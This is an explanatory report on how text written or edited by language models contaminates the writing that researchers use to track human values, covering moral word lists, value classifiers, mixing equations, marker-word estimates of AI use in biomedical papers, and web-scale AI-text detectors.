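# AI-written text in the record of human values: how much there is, what it changes, and whether human value change can still be measured

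## How writing is used to track values, and how AI text gets into it

Social scientists can study a population's values by surveying people or by analyzing trace data, which are records people leave in the ordinary course of life, such as posts, reviews, books and papers. Trace data are cheap to collect and reach back decades, sometimes centuries. But since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a growing share of new writing has come from large language models, programs that learn the patterns of language from huge collections of text and then write or reword text on request. When the values expressed in new writing seem to change, the cause may be a change in people's own values, the text the models produce, or the models' influence on people's values.

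To infer values from text, a researcher needs a value measure, which is a rule that turns text into a score. The simplest rule counts words.

### Counting moral words

Many word lists come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that moral judgment draws on five separate kinds of intuition: Harm (cruelty and care), Fairness (cheating, equality and rights), Ingroup (loyalty and betrayal), Authority (obedience and respect for tradition) and Purity (sanctity and contamination). The Moral Foundations Dictionary assigns words to each foundation. *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* explains that "compassion" and "brutality" both belong to Harm, for example, and "duty" and "overthrowing" to Authority. The dictionary's first version had around 32 words per foundation, and the second has around 210.

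In *Twentieth century morality*, Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019) used the older dictionary to track moral language in English-language books from 1900 to 2007. They looked up how often 304 words and word stems appeared in Google Books each year, with the words sorted into lists for the five foundations and one for morality in general ("good", "evil", "wrong"). They then scored each word's frequency in each year as a percentage of its peak and averaged the scores on each list. A ten-point gap between two years therefore means that the words on a list changed in frequency by an average of a tenth of their own peaks.

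The six curves followed different trends. General moral words fell steeply until about 1980 and then rose again, and Purity words followed much the same pattern. Ingroup words rose throughout the century, while Harm words declined gradually until about 1960 and rose sharply after 1980. Authority words peaked in the late 1960s. The Fairness list was not a reliable measure. When Wheeler and colleagues split it at random, the two halves correlated at −0.82, meaning that one half tended to rise while the other fell, so the list's average is close to meaningless.

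The Authority peak was strongest for the list's "vice" words, such as "rebel", "dissent" and "disobey". A high Authority score in 1968 shows that authors were writing a lot about authority, but not necessarily that they had come to revere it. Wheeler and colleagues therefore use the term "cultural salience", which refers to how much attention a topic gets, regardless of whether people approve of it.

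### Classifiers and stance scores

Separating attention from approval requires a method that analyses whole sentences. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that learns from examples labelled by people and then labels new text. The labels usually come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who treats values as beliefs about desirable goals that hold across situations, guide choices and are ranked by importance. He named ten: power, achievement, hedonism (pleasure), stimulation (novelty and challenge), self-direction (independent thought), universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for those close to one), tradition, conformity and security.

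*Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (Borenstein, Arora and colleagues, 2024) applied this scheme to Reddit, a site with thousands of topical forums. The posts and comments date from January to August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so the sample should be nearly free of AI text. One classifier estimates the probability that a post expresses each of the ten values. Where the probability exceeds 0.5, a second classifier predicts whether the post favours or opposes the value. Averaging the results over a forum's posts gives the forum's value profile. The forums with the strongest signal for tradition include one for religion and one for atheism, so the second classifier is needed to tell them apart.

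To check the classifier, three people ranked sample posts by how strongly they related to a value. Their rankings correlated with one another at 0.63, where 1 would be identical order, and the classifier's ranking correlated with their average at 0.51. On stance, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.72. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a classifier finds more of the cases it should and raises fewer false alarms.) Classifiers do worse with finer sets of values. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) used 74,000 sentences from news articles and political manifestos and a later version of Schwartz's theory that has 19 values. Its classifier reached an F1 of about 0.73 at detecting whether a sentence expressed any value at all. For identifying which value, the best combination of models had an average F1 of 0.33 across the 19 values, and a good part of the gain over the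 baseline came from changing the probability cut-off for assigning a label.

A classifier that performs poorly on single sentences can still produce a useful series when its results are averaged over millions of them. If it makes the same kinds of mistake every year, the whole curve is too high or too low but keeps its shape. With AI text, the mistakes may no longer stay the same, because the style of writing changes from one year to the next and a classifier trained on human sentences may misclassify the new style in a consistent direction.

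Some researchers ask a language model to rate texts instead of using a purpose-built classifier, but the ratings can depend on the model. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several models score the same texts from −10 to 10 on Schwartz's values, and found that the sign of the score differed between models in 48% of cases. Asking the models to rank texts against each other reduced this to 29%, which is still high.

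A stance score is narrower, because it measures only where a text stands on a single issue. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). A classifier first converts a post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares the embedding with the averages for posts that people had labelled "in favour" and "against", and gives a higher score the closer the post is to the "in favour" average. Five such classifiers score each post, and the more accurate ones get more weight.

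### What the score is a score of

All of these methods measure the values people express in public. The evidence is mixed on whether these match the values the same people would report to an interviewer.

Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters*, followed 21,576 British Twitter users from November 2019 to June 2020. They adjusted a language model to each week's tweets, asked it survey questions from the polling company YouGov, and compared its answers with those of a representative sample of British adults. For several collective emotions, the model's answers closely tracked the survey results over time. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, found much weaker agreement between texts and survey answers. They studied 348 organisations and individuals who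 had both filled in a questionnaire and submitted a free text to the European Commission's consultation on AI regulation. A language model scored the texts for concern about safety, rights and explainability. Its scores hardly varied over five runs, but their correlations with the same respondents' questionnaire answers were only between 0.03 and 0.18. Business associations expressed more concern in their public texts than in the questionnaire.

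Both findings can be true because Ahnert and colleagues compared weeks during a pandemic that changed everyone's mood at once, while Batzdorfer and Santagiustina compared individual respondents, each of whom had an audience to please. A text series may track large shifts in a population even where it provides little information about any one member. But "human value" measured from text always means the value that human writing expresses.

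### Why AI researchers want these series

People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, also have reason to track values. Developers commonly tune a model on people's judgments of which of its answers is better. Kim and colleagues argue that these preferences are shallow and change with context, and that values are a better target because they are more stable. But values can still change over time, and a system that had learned its morality from the writing of an age that accepted slavery would have learned to accept it too.

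This worry led Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) to build *ProgressGym*, which tests alignment methods on nine centuries of text, from 1221 to 2022. They trained a language model on each century's writing to stand in for the people of that century, and scored the texts along value dimensions. The score for religion, for example, peaks in the sixteenth century and drops after the seventeenth. Three tasks test whether an alignment method can keep up with values as they change, predict where they are going, and cope when the AI system's own output alters the values it is learning from. The historical series provides the correct answers for all three. Anyone who extends the series past 2022 will have to decide what to do with text that language models wrote.

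### The circle

The difficulty is easiest to see one step at a time.

1. People write posts, reviews, articles and books, and their values leave marks in the wording.
2. Developers train a language model on that writing and tune it on people's judgments of its answers.
3. People use the model to write new text or to reword their drafts, and publish the result under their own names.
4. Researchers collect the published text and score it as evidence of what people value.
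5. Developers collect it too, and train the next model on it.

The measurement is already wrong at step 4, even if nobody ever changes their mind, because part of what the researcher counts as new testimony from people was generated by a model from older testimony and shaped by its developer's choices.

AI text that exactly echoed human opinion would do less damage, because it would leave the current average unchanged, though it would still hide any change in people since the model was trained. But models don't seem to echo human opinion exactly. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models with respondents to the World Values Survey in four countries and found that over 94% of the models' answers differed statistically from the human benchmark. In a large survey, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so this figure shows that divergence is widespread but not how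 large it is. It is still enough to rule out treating AI text as a neutral copy of human opinion.

The circle may also change people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this as double counting. A person tells a language model what they believe, and the model incorporates the belief. When the model later repeats it, the person takes this as independent agreement and grows more confident, and the model then learns from that greater confidence. In the paper's mathematical version, one model talks to N − 1 people, each trying to estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy observations. The model gives each person's stated belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the model's belief a weight λ₂. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group fails to settle on the truth, with probability one. For a hundred people, it is enough for both weights to be just above 0.1.

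The theorem describes a simple world in which people never talk to each other and the thing they estimate has a true value, which is an awkward assumption for moral questions. The paper also notes that people tend to trust a source less as the crowd behind it grows, and that fact-checking counteracts lock-in. Even if the model's assumptions and its lock-in result are wrong, double counting still affects measurement, because a researcher who reads AI text as independent evidence of human values makes the same mistake as the people in the model.

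### Four routes into the record

AI can shift a time series of values measured from text by generating whole texts, editing what people write, leading people to imitate its writing, or changing who posts and how much. A single post can involve more than one of these, but they need different corrections.

In full generation, the model supplies most of the wording, as when a shop owner asks for twenty friendly replies to customers and posts them unread. In editing, a person writes a text and a model rewords it. Tsirtsis and colleagues imagine a user who drafts a mild post saying that AI might be a useful tool for personalising education, presses a button marked "Improve my post", and gets back a call to embrace AI and revolutionise education for every student. The user still favours AI in schools, but a stance score would rate the new version as more strongly in favour.

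Imitation needs no AI at the moment of writing. People pick up wording or opinions from AI text and later use them unaided. If they have picked up only the wording, a word list will register a change in values that never took place. If they have picked up the opinion, human values really have changed and the series is right to say so, though the cause lies with the models. (A later section takes up the evidence that people do imitate.)

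Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) make similar distinctions for online studies with paid participants in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*. Some participants use a model to help with wording or translation, and some hand over the whole task. Others don't use a model in the study but behave differently because they have used AI elsewhere or expect to encounter it. The authors stress that the first two uses lie on a continuum with no clear cut-off. The same is true of posts and reviews, where a model's heavy edit of a two-line draft is hard to distinguish from text the model generated itself. The last group also includes people who avoid phrases that sound like AI, which shifts word counts just as imitating those phrases does.

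Their map has no close counterpart to the fourth route, a change in who posts and how much. A study normally takes one set of answers from each participant, whereas on the open web a person can post once a year or fifty times a day. Suppose that half of a forum's users express some value in 60% of their posts, the other half express it in 20%, and everyone posts equally often. The value then appears in 40% of the forum's posts. If AI tools let the first half post twice as much, and reproduce their views perfectly, that share rises to about 47% even though nobody's values have changed.

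This kind of distortion is older than language models. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus*, showed that Google Books works like a library with one copy of each book, so a prolific author counts for more than a widely read one. They also showed that scientific texts took up a growing part of it through the twentieth century. For example, capitalized "Figure", as in a diagram's caption, overtakes "figure" in the 1960s. Of the English collections they examined, only the second version of the fiction set was not heavily influenced by professional writing. Wheeler and colleagues used the general English collection, and they answer that some kinds of moral language rose despite the influx of neutral scientific prose. This is a fair defence of the rises, but not of the long fall in general moral words before 1980, because more scientific prose would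 produce a fall by itself.

### A mixing equation

For full generation, the effect on a series is a matter of averages:

M = (1 − s)H + sA

M is the score the researcher observes, H is the score of the human-written documents, and A is the score of the AI-written ones. The AI share, s, is the fraction of documents that come from a model.

Suppose a classifier finds support for some value in 40% of human posts and 60% of AI posts. Before language models, the AI share of posts, s, is 0, and measured support, M, is 40%. When s later reaches 25%, M = 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 60% = 45%. A researcher unaware of the AI share reports a five-point rise in support, although people's values haven't changed.

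The error can also reverse the apparent direction of a real change. If human support falls from 40% to 35% over the same years, M = 0.75 × 35% + 0.25 × 60% = 41.25%. The researcher reports a small rise when human support has fallen five points. In this example, human support would have to drop below about 33% for the observed series to fall.

The error is s(A − H), so a large AI share causes little error where models and people score alike, and a modest share causes a lot where they differ widely. A includes any systematic error the classifier makes in reading AI prose. H describes only the people who still write for themselves, so if those who hand their writing to a model already held different views, H changes when they stop writing their own text, which is the fourth route again. A later section covers whether H can be recovered from M.

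The equation doesn't fit editing well, because it treats each AI document as a draw from the model's own values, while an edited text still carries its author's view. Tsirtsis and colleagues have a model that fits editing better. In its simplest form, the opinion in the edited text is mx + (1 − m)ν, where x is the author's opinion, ν (the Greek letter nu) is a neutral point towards which the AI system pulls every text, and m, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the author's opinion.

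Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of all posts pass through an editor with m = 0.8 and ν = 60%. If human support is 40%, the edited posts average 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44%, and the whole collection averages 41%, compared with the 45% that the mixing equation gave for s = 25% and A = 60%. If human support then falls to 35%, the observed score falls to 36.25%, so a real decline of 5 points is measured as 4.75. Editing a quarter of the posts this way changes the average as much as generating a twentieth of them would.

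An estimate of the AI share can therefore be very misleading if it combines text that models wrote with text they only reworded. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, a chapter of *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), concludes that language models could have produced or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. In the equation, s should be 16.9% if the models wrote those passages outright, but only a fraction of that if they reworded reviewers' drafts and the reviewers kept most of their opinions. We can't tell which from the estimate alone.

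## Scientific papers: estimating the AI share from word frequencies

Scientific papers carry dates, follow a stable format and sit in large public archives, so researchers can compare the wording of millions of them from before and after ChatGPT's release. *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) makes this comparison for 1,194,287 English-language papers from 2017 to 2025 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. It estimates that 89% of the papers from December 2025 contain some AI-generated or AI-edited text.

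The method estimates the AI share of the whole collection from how often certain words appear in it. Unlike a detector, it does not classify individual papers as AI-written or not.

### From one word to a lower bound

The words come from an earlier study by an overlapping team, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025). The team looked for words that were much more common in 2024 abstracts than expected from earlier years. They found 379 that have nothing to do with a paper's subject, such as "these", "potential" and "delves". A new disease or technique can make a technical term more common, but there is no obvious reason it would do the same for "these".

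The calculation needs two numbers for each marker word. The first, q, is the fraction of documents that contain the word at least once, so an abstract with five uses of "delves" counts the same as one with a single use. The second, p, is the human baseline, the fraction that would contain the word if nobody used language models. Nobody can observe p after 2022, so Holzwarth and colleagues estimate it by fitting a straight line to the word's frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extending it to 2025.

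In December 2025, "these" appeared in half of all abstracts (q = 0.50), while the baseline predicted a third (p = 0.33). If the baseline is right, language models must have put the word into at least 17% of abstracts.

This gap is too low as an estimate of the AI share, because some of the abstracts that went through a model would have contained "these" anyway. The mixing equation from the previous section can correct for this, with word frequencies in place of value scores:

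q = (1 − s)p + sa

Here s is the AI share, counting AI-generated and AI-edited texts together, and a is the fraction of those texts that contain the word. Solving for s gives

s = (q − p)/(a − p)

The difficulty is that a is also unknown. But it can't be larger than 1, and setting it to 1 makes the denominator as large as possible and the share as small as possible:

s ≥ (q − p)/(1 − p)

For "these", this is 0.17/0.67, so at least 25% of the abstracts were AI-generated or AI-edited. The true share would equal this bound only if every AI-generated or AI-edited abstract contained "these".

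### Pooling the words

Holzwarth and colleagues count the documents that contain any word from a long list of marker words. They pool the words because no single one appears in every text that a model has written or edited, but nearly every such text may contain at least one word from the list.

Counting texts that contain any of several marker words can bring the lower bound closer to the true AI share. In an invented example, the true share is 50%, and each marker word appears independently in 5% of human texts and 20% of AI texts. One word gives a lower bound of only 8%. With ten words, 40% of human texts and 89% of AI texts contain at least one, and the bound rises to 41%. With twenty words it reaches 48%, because almost all AI texts then contain at least one.

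But adding words also raises the human baseline. Once almost every human text contains a marker word, 1 − p is so small that a small error in p causes a large error in the result. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore pool all the words below each of several frequency thresholds and discard any pool whose standard error (the typical size of its random error) exceeds 2.5 percentage points. From the remaining pools, they choose the one with the highest bound. Since q is usually close to 1 in that pool, they argue that a must also be close to 1, and they treat the bound as an estimate of the AI share itself.

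They checked this step with a simulation of 100,000 texts and 500 marker words. They set the true AI share at values from 0 to 100%, and the procedure's estimate was within two percentage points each time. The largest simple frequency gap gave an estimate that was far too low.

The simulation shows that pooling works when the baseline is known. It didn't test how well the baseline can be estimated, because it took the human frequencies directly from simulated texts without AI instead of fitting a line to past years and predicting later ones. It also assumed that marker words appear independently of each other. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) reviews research finding that real marker words tend to cluster in the same papers. If they do, more AI-edited texts will contain no marker words than the simulation assumes, and the estimate will be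 too low. It will also be too low when a model changes only a few commas in a text, because such edits add no marker words.

### What the 89% counts

The estimate for full papers was 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, rising to 89% in the last month of that year. Longer texts give authors more opportunities to use a model, and give the model more opportunities to use a marker word. To compare sections fairly, Holzwarth and colleagues repeated the analysis on random passages of 255 words, about the length of an abstract. These are the results for December 2025:

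| Part of the paper | Share with signs of AI, whole part | Share with signs of AI, 255-word passages |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper (without abstract) | 89% | 40% |

The 89% in the last row is the share of papers with signs of AI anywhere in their several thousand words, not the share of text that models wrote. Among random passages from the same papers, 40% show such signs. Even this is not the share of words that came from a model, since one reworded sentence can be enough to put a marker word into a passage.

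In the Discussion, authors interpret their results and explain why they matter, so this section probably contains the most value judgments. It also has the highest AI share, more than twice that of the Methods for passages of equal length. Someone measuring the values that scientists express would therefore encounter more AI text than the 40% average suggests.

The differences between countries are even larger. For papers published in 2025, the estimate is 85% where the first author works in South Korea, 82% for China and 80% for Taiwan, but 39% for the United States and 28% for the United Kingdom. Countries with mostly native English speakers average 37%, and the rest of the world averages 72%. This is probably because people use language models to write in a foreign language. In *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern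 in 69,209 health informatics papers. Papers that a classifier labelled as AI-assisted were more likely to have first authors from countries where English is not the main language.

Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may instead use models just as much but be better at noticing and deleting unnatural words. If so, differences in editing skill explain some of the gap between countries. The British estimate is also fragile, because the marker words already appeared in 91% of British papers in 2022 and reached 95% in 2025, so it depends on a small change in the few papers without them. Lowering the baseline by one percentage point would raise the British estimate by about nine.

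In 2022, the same set of marker words appeared in 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 79% of papers from elsewhere. By 2025, the figures were 96% and 95%. Whatever caused this convergence, a researcher who compared cultures by counting words would find that a clear difference had almost vanished in three years, even if the scientists thought no more alike than before.

### Why earlier estimates were lower

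Kobak and colleagues estimated that models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. For the same year, Holzwarth and colleagues give 31% for abstracts and 52% for full papers. The 13.5% figure is a lower bound because it is the frequency gap, q − p, for pooled marker words, so the two results don't conflict. Kobak and colleagues found that this lower bound varied from under 5% to over 40% between research fields, countries and journals.

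Other researchers who used frequency gaps got similar results. Gray searched the full text of papers in the Dimensions database and treated the fastest yearly growth of each word or group of words before 2023 as the upper limit of normal growth. Use of "additionally", for example, had never grown by more than 9% in a year, but grew by 20% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The surplus above the limit came to roughly 11–12% of 2024 papers for the groups with the strongest signal. As a check, Gray repeated the calculation for "red", "blue" and "yellow", words that models are not expected to overuse, and found a surplus of only 0.6%. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (a 2026 analysis of abstracts in that field) estimates the AI share at 15.3% in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025.

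In *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles*, Siler (2026) compared how densely papers used marker words before and after 2022, and estimated the AI share at 12% in 2023 and 57% in 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues consider these estimates too low as well, because the method assumes that human and AI texts never use marker words at the same rate.

The mixture method estimates the unknown a from a sample of AI text instead of setting it to 1. Researchers ask a language model to write or revise some papers, then count the words in its output and in papers from before ChatGPT. They find the blend of the two sets of word frequencies that best matches the papers being studied, and the proportion of AI text in that blend is the estimated AI share. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 1,121,912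 preprints and published papers from January 2020 to September 2024. By the end of that period, the estimated AI share was more than a fifth for computer-science abstracts and about 9% for the Nature family of journals.

The method can give inconsistent estimates. For computer-science abstracts from early 2024, an earlier study by Liang's group estimated an AI share of 18%, while Geng and Trotta's *Is ChatGPT transforming academics' writing style?* (2024) estimated 35%. Holzwarth and colleagues attributed the difference to the models and prompts that each team used to produce its sample of AI text.

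Two teams can get very different AI shares from the same abstracts if they use different prompts to generate their samples of AI text. Suppose a word appears in 10% of human abstracts and in 20% of the abstracts under study. If one team's AI sample contains the word 60% of the time, the formula gives an AI share of (0.20 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10), or 20%. If the other team's sample contains it only 40% of the time, the share is (0.20 − 0.10)/(0.40 − 0.10), or 33%.

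Real prompts can differ by more than that. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, write Korean abstracts from the titles of real papers. The Korean verb for "contribute" appeared in 77% of them. When the same model only polished existing abstracts, the verb appeared in 8%, close to the 6% in the originals. A mixture estimate therefore requires knowing how authors use their models, which they usually don't disclose.

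Holzwarth and colleagues pool words until a is close to 1, so they don't have to choose a prompt. This is an advantage over the mixture method, but both methods depend on the human baseline.

### Can the human baseline be trusted?

Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate depends entirely on the baseline, and that extending a line from 2022 becomes harder to justify each year. The line assumes that people who write without AI would have kept changing their vocabulary at the old pace. There are two reasons to doubt this.

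Imitation is one source of error, because the method counts unaided writing as AI if its author has picked up the marker words. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) reports a moderate rise of such words in unscripted podcasts, where speakers choose their own words (see the later section on speech).

Pooling makes the estimate more vulnerable to imitation, because a writer needs to pick up only one word from the list to move a paper into the other group. The size of the effect is easy to see if the formula is rearranged:

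1 − s = (1 − q)/(1 − p)

The human share is the fraction of papers with no marker word, divided by the fraction that would have had none without AI. In the word set that Holzwarth and colleagues used to compare countries, 5% of all 2025 papers had no marker word, and the estimated AI share of 68% implies that about 16% would have had none without AI. If people writing unaided had imitated AI's vocabulary enough to reduce that 16% to 10%, the estimated AI share would be 50%, 18 points lower.

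The other reason is that people avoid words known as signs of AI writing. Several studies of AI vocabulary attracted wide attention in March and April 2024. Gray recounts that some of the best-known marker words then suddenly became less common in new papers, while less famous ones kept rising. Avoidance makes the estimate too low in one of two ways. If people who write unaided drop "delve" because it sounds like AI, the true baseline falls below the line. If people who use AI delete "delve" from the output, a falls, and some of their papers look human-written.

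Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which of the two effects is larger. They believe both are smaller and slower than the effect of direct AI editing. That seems reasonable for 2023 and 2024, but it gets less certain as people spend more years reading AI text.

The marker words also go out of date. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that words favoured by AI rise and fall as developers release new models. In the Korean abstracts, Lee found that "contribute" fell from 11.9% in 2025 to 7.8% in 2026, while "suggest" rose from 13.0% to 21.4%. The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models in Lee's tests wrote "contribute" much less often than the 2024 models did. Anyone using a 2024 word list would mistake the fall in "contribute" for a decline in AI use, when authors may have switched to a newer model. Holzwarth and colleagues checked that almost all of their words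 were still elevated in 2025, but anyone who repeats the study in later years will need to update the list.

### A test on years without AI

Running the method on years when the true AI share is zero tests part of the baseline. Lee did this with 398,296 Korean abstracts from 2018 to August 2026 and some more from 2017. For example, Lee extended a line through the word frequencies of 2017 and 2018 to predict those of 2022. Any surplus over the prediction must be a false alarm, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022.

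Lee applied the test to frequency gaps, q − p. When every word was eligible, false alarms reached 6.3 percentage points, mostly because the frequencies of very common words drift a little. Requiring the word to also be at least one and a half times as common as predicted reduced them to between 0.1 and 2.2 points. For pooled words, the largest false alarm was 2.9 points.

The surplus in recent years is far larger. To avoid choosing words that rose by chance, Lee selected them in one half of the journals and measured them in the other half. The 47 words selected for 2026 appeared in 60.1% of that year's abstracts, against a prediction of 27.0%, a gap of 33.0 points. The gap was 7.8 points in 2024 and 20.6 in 2025. No word met the criteria in 2023.

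The 2026 prediction uses five years of data to look four years ahead, and the collection doesn't go back far enough to test exactly that on years before AI. A more fundamental limit is that data from before AI can show how far vocabulary drifts by itself, but not how much people imitate AI.

Lee has some indirect evidence on this. If people were picking up new words one at a time, there would be no strong reason for abstracts with the new words to contain fewer of the old ones. In 2019, abstracts with the later marker words were no less likely than others to contain a plain Korean verb for "take a look at". In 2026, only 7.3% of abstracts with the marker words contained it, against 12.7% of the others. We would expect this if something rewrote whole abstracts in a new style. A language model is the obvious candidate, although an author who had adopted the entire style would leave the same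 pattern.

### Topaz and Bahl's objection

Topaz and Bahl, whose objection Lee reports, argue that a change in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how many people use AI. To calibrate marker words, researchers would have to check them against known cases, but nobody has a large collection of recent papers with a reliable record of which ones a model edited. Topaz and Bahl also warn against using these estimates to explain who adopts AI and why.

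The Korean data support them on the first point. From the same abstracts in the same year, Lee gets very different shares depending on what one assumes:

- The gap for pooled words gives a floor of 33.0%.
- The estimator from Holzwarth and colleagues gives 72.1%.
- If models had drafted the abstracts in the way they did in Lee's experiments, the share would be between 77% and 97%. Once the statistical uncertainty is included, this range runs from 58% to more than 100%, which is impossible.
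- If models had only polished the abstracts, as in Lee's editing experiment, no share would be large enough to produce the observed vocabulary.

Some of the change may not come from the models. The Korean word for "structural" rose from 2.4% of abstracts in 2022 to 15.1% in 2026, one of the largest increases. But the five models that Lee tested used it in 2% to 6% of their abstracts in most conditions, and never in more than 6%. Authors may be using other models or prompts, or Korean academics may have adopted the word for other reasons. The topics of papers may also have changed. When Lee counted only the words that three language models all classified as style, the surplus fell from 33.0 points to 14.7. But matching each 2026 abstract with an older one on a similar topic did not reduce the surplus.

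Topaz and Bahl are therefore right about precise figures such as 89%, which could be off by a lot without anyone noticing. Their objection is much weaker against the claim that AI use is widespread. A surplus of 33 points is more than eleven times the largest false alarm for pooled words. Natural drift in word use could explain it only if the drift sped up enormously just after the models spread.

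### What researchers report about themselves

Surveys offer a check that doesn't depend on vocabulary. Holzwarth and colleagues compiled ten of them. In 2023, between 20% and 27% of respondents said they used language models for tasks such as refining, summarising or writing text. The estimated share of papers with signs of AI that year was 19%. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents said they used language models for writing assistance, and the estimate for that year is 77%.

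The agreement is encouraging but partly accidental, because surveys count people and the estimate counts papers. Biomedical papers usually have several authors, and a paper will contain AI text if any one of them uses a model to write their part. If three people each write a part and each has an independent 30% chance of using a model, 66% of their papers will contain AI text, but a survey would report 30%. On the other hand, someone who says they use AI for writing may not use it for every paper. Respondents may also hide their use, and people interested in AI may be more likely to answer.

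The surveys, unlike the word counts, give some evidence of whether the models write the text or reword it. In *Nature*'s survey of 5,229 researchers in spring 2024, 28% said they had used AI to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. The proportions may have changed since then, and drafting is more embarrassing to admit than editing. But if editing is still more common, most of the AI share in scientific papers began as human writing, and the simple mixing equation would overstate how far the models have displaced the authors' views.

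Editing can still distort a value measure by replacing words. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* tracked the frequency of 14,484 English words in scientific papers and found that the trend changed after 2022 for slightly more than a thousand of them. It calls this negligible compared with the tens of millions of distinct strings in the papers. But most of those strings are presumably rare names and technical terms, while a marker word like "these" appears in half of all abstracts.

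"Good" is one of the words that declined, and it is also on the list of general moral words that Wheeler and colleagues used to track morality in books. In scientific papers "good" describes results more often than deeds, but both uses count toward a word-list score for moral language. If a model replaces "good agreement" with "strong agreement" in thousands of papers, that score will fall even if no scientist's values have changed.

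## Web pages: estimating the AI share with detectors

Counting marker words suits scientific papers, but the open web is far more mixed, with recipes, court notices, hotel listings and fan sites in a single crawl. Researchers have therefore mostly estimated the web's AI share with detectors, programs that score a single document for signs of AI authorship. Their estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from 10% to about 50%.

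### How a detector works

A supervised detector learns from labelled examples. Open Pangram, a free detector from the company Pangram, is a small general-purpose language model trained further on texts labelled as human-written, AI-edited or AI-generated. It gives each text a score between 0 (human) and 1 (AI-generated). *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats scores below 0.16 as human, scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited and higher scores as AI-generated.

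Such a supervised detector learns from examples which patterns to look for. In the same paper's sample, "notably" is 27 times as common in AI-edited texts as in human ones, and "consequently" about 21 times. The detector can learn these differences along with many that are harder to name. But because it depends on its examples, it may miss AI text from a newer model or in an unfamiliar language.

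Binoculars needs no labelled examples. It relies on how language models write: they assign a probability to every possible next word and mostly choose probable ones, so other models can predict their text fairly well. Perplexity is a measure of this predictability, and it is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually follow.

Perplexity alone would be a poor detector, because an AI-written page about an odd subject also contains many improbable words. Binoculars corrects for this with a second model. At each point in the text, it calculates how improbable the second model's likely choices of next word would be according to the first model. The average over the text gives the cross-perplexity, and the score is a ratio:

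score = log(perplexity) / log(cross-perplexity)

An unusual subject raises both numbers, so the ratio changes little. A human writer often chooses words that neither model was likely to produce, which raises only the top number. A low score therefore suggests AI text. The method fails on passages that models have memorised. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) used Binoculars to find machine-written websites, and one of its false positives was a site that hosts the Bible.

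The two detectors also treat mixed authorship differently. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 258 texts that people had written with current language models, which supplied a median of 77% of the text. Open Pangram flagged 94% of these documents and Binoculars only 34%. An AI share based on Open Pangram therefore counts AI-edited as well as AI-generated text.

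### From flagged pages to the AI share

The fraction of pages that a detector flags is not the AI share, because detectors make two kinds of mistake. The false-positive rate is the fraction of human-written documents that the detector wrongly flags. The sensitivity is the fraction of AI-generated or AI-edited documents that it correctly flags. With s for the AI share,

flagged rate = s × sensitivity + (1 − s) × false-positive rate

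This is the mixing equation again, with flags in place of value scores. Solving it for s gives a formula that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

s = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

We can try it on figures from Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026). The centre ran Open Pangram on pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives much of the public web about once a month. The detector flagged about 1.07% of .com pages from before ChatGPT. Hardly any of those pages can have been AI-written, so 1.07% is a reasonable estimate of the false-positive rate. In the samples from January 2026 onwards, the detector flagged 9.35%.

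If the sensitivity is 0.8, the AI share is (0.0935 − 0.0107)/(0.8 − 0.0107), or about 10.5%. If it is 0.5, the share is about 17%. Both sensitivities are assumptions. To measure the detector's actual sensitivity, researchers would need a large sample of recent web pages with reliable records of who or what wrote them, and no such sample exists.

False positives matter most where AI text is rare. In an example from He and colleagues, 5% of websites are machine-written, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 1% of the human-written sites. About a sixth of the flagged sites are then human-written.

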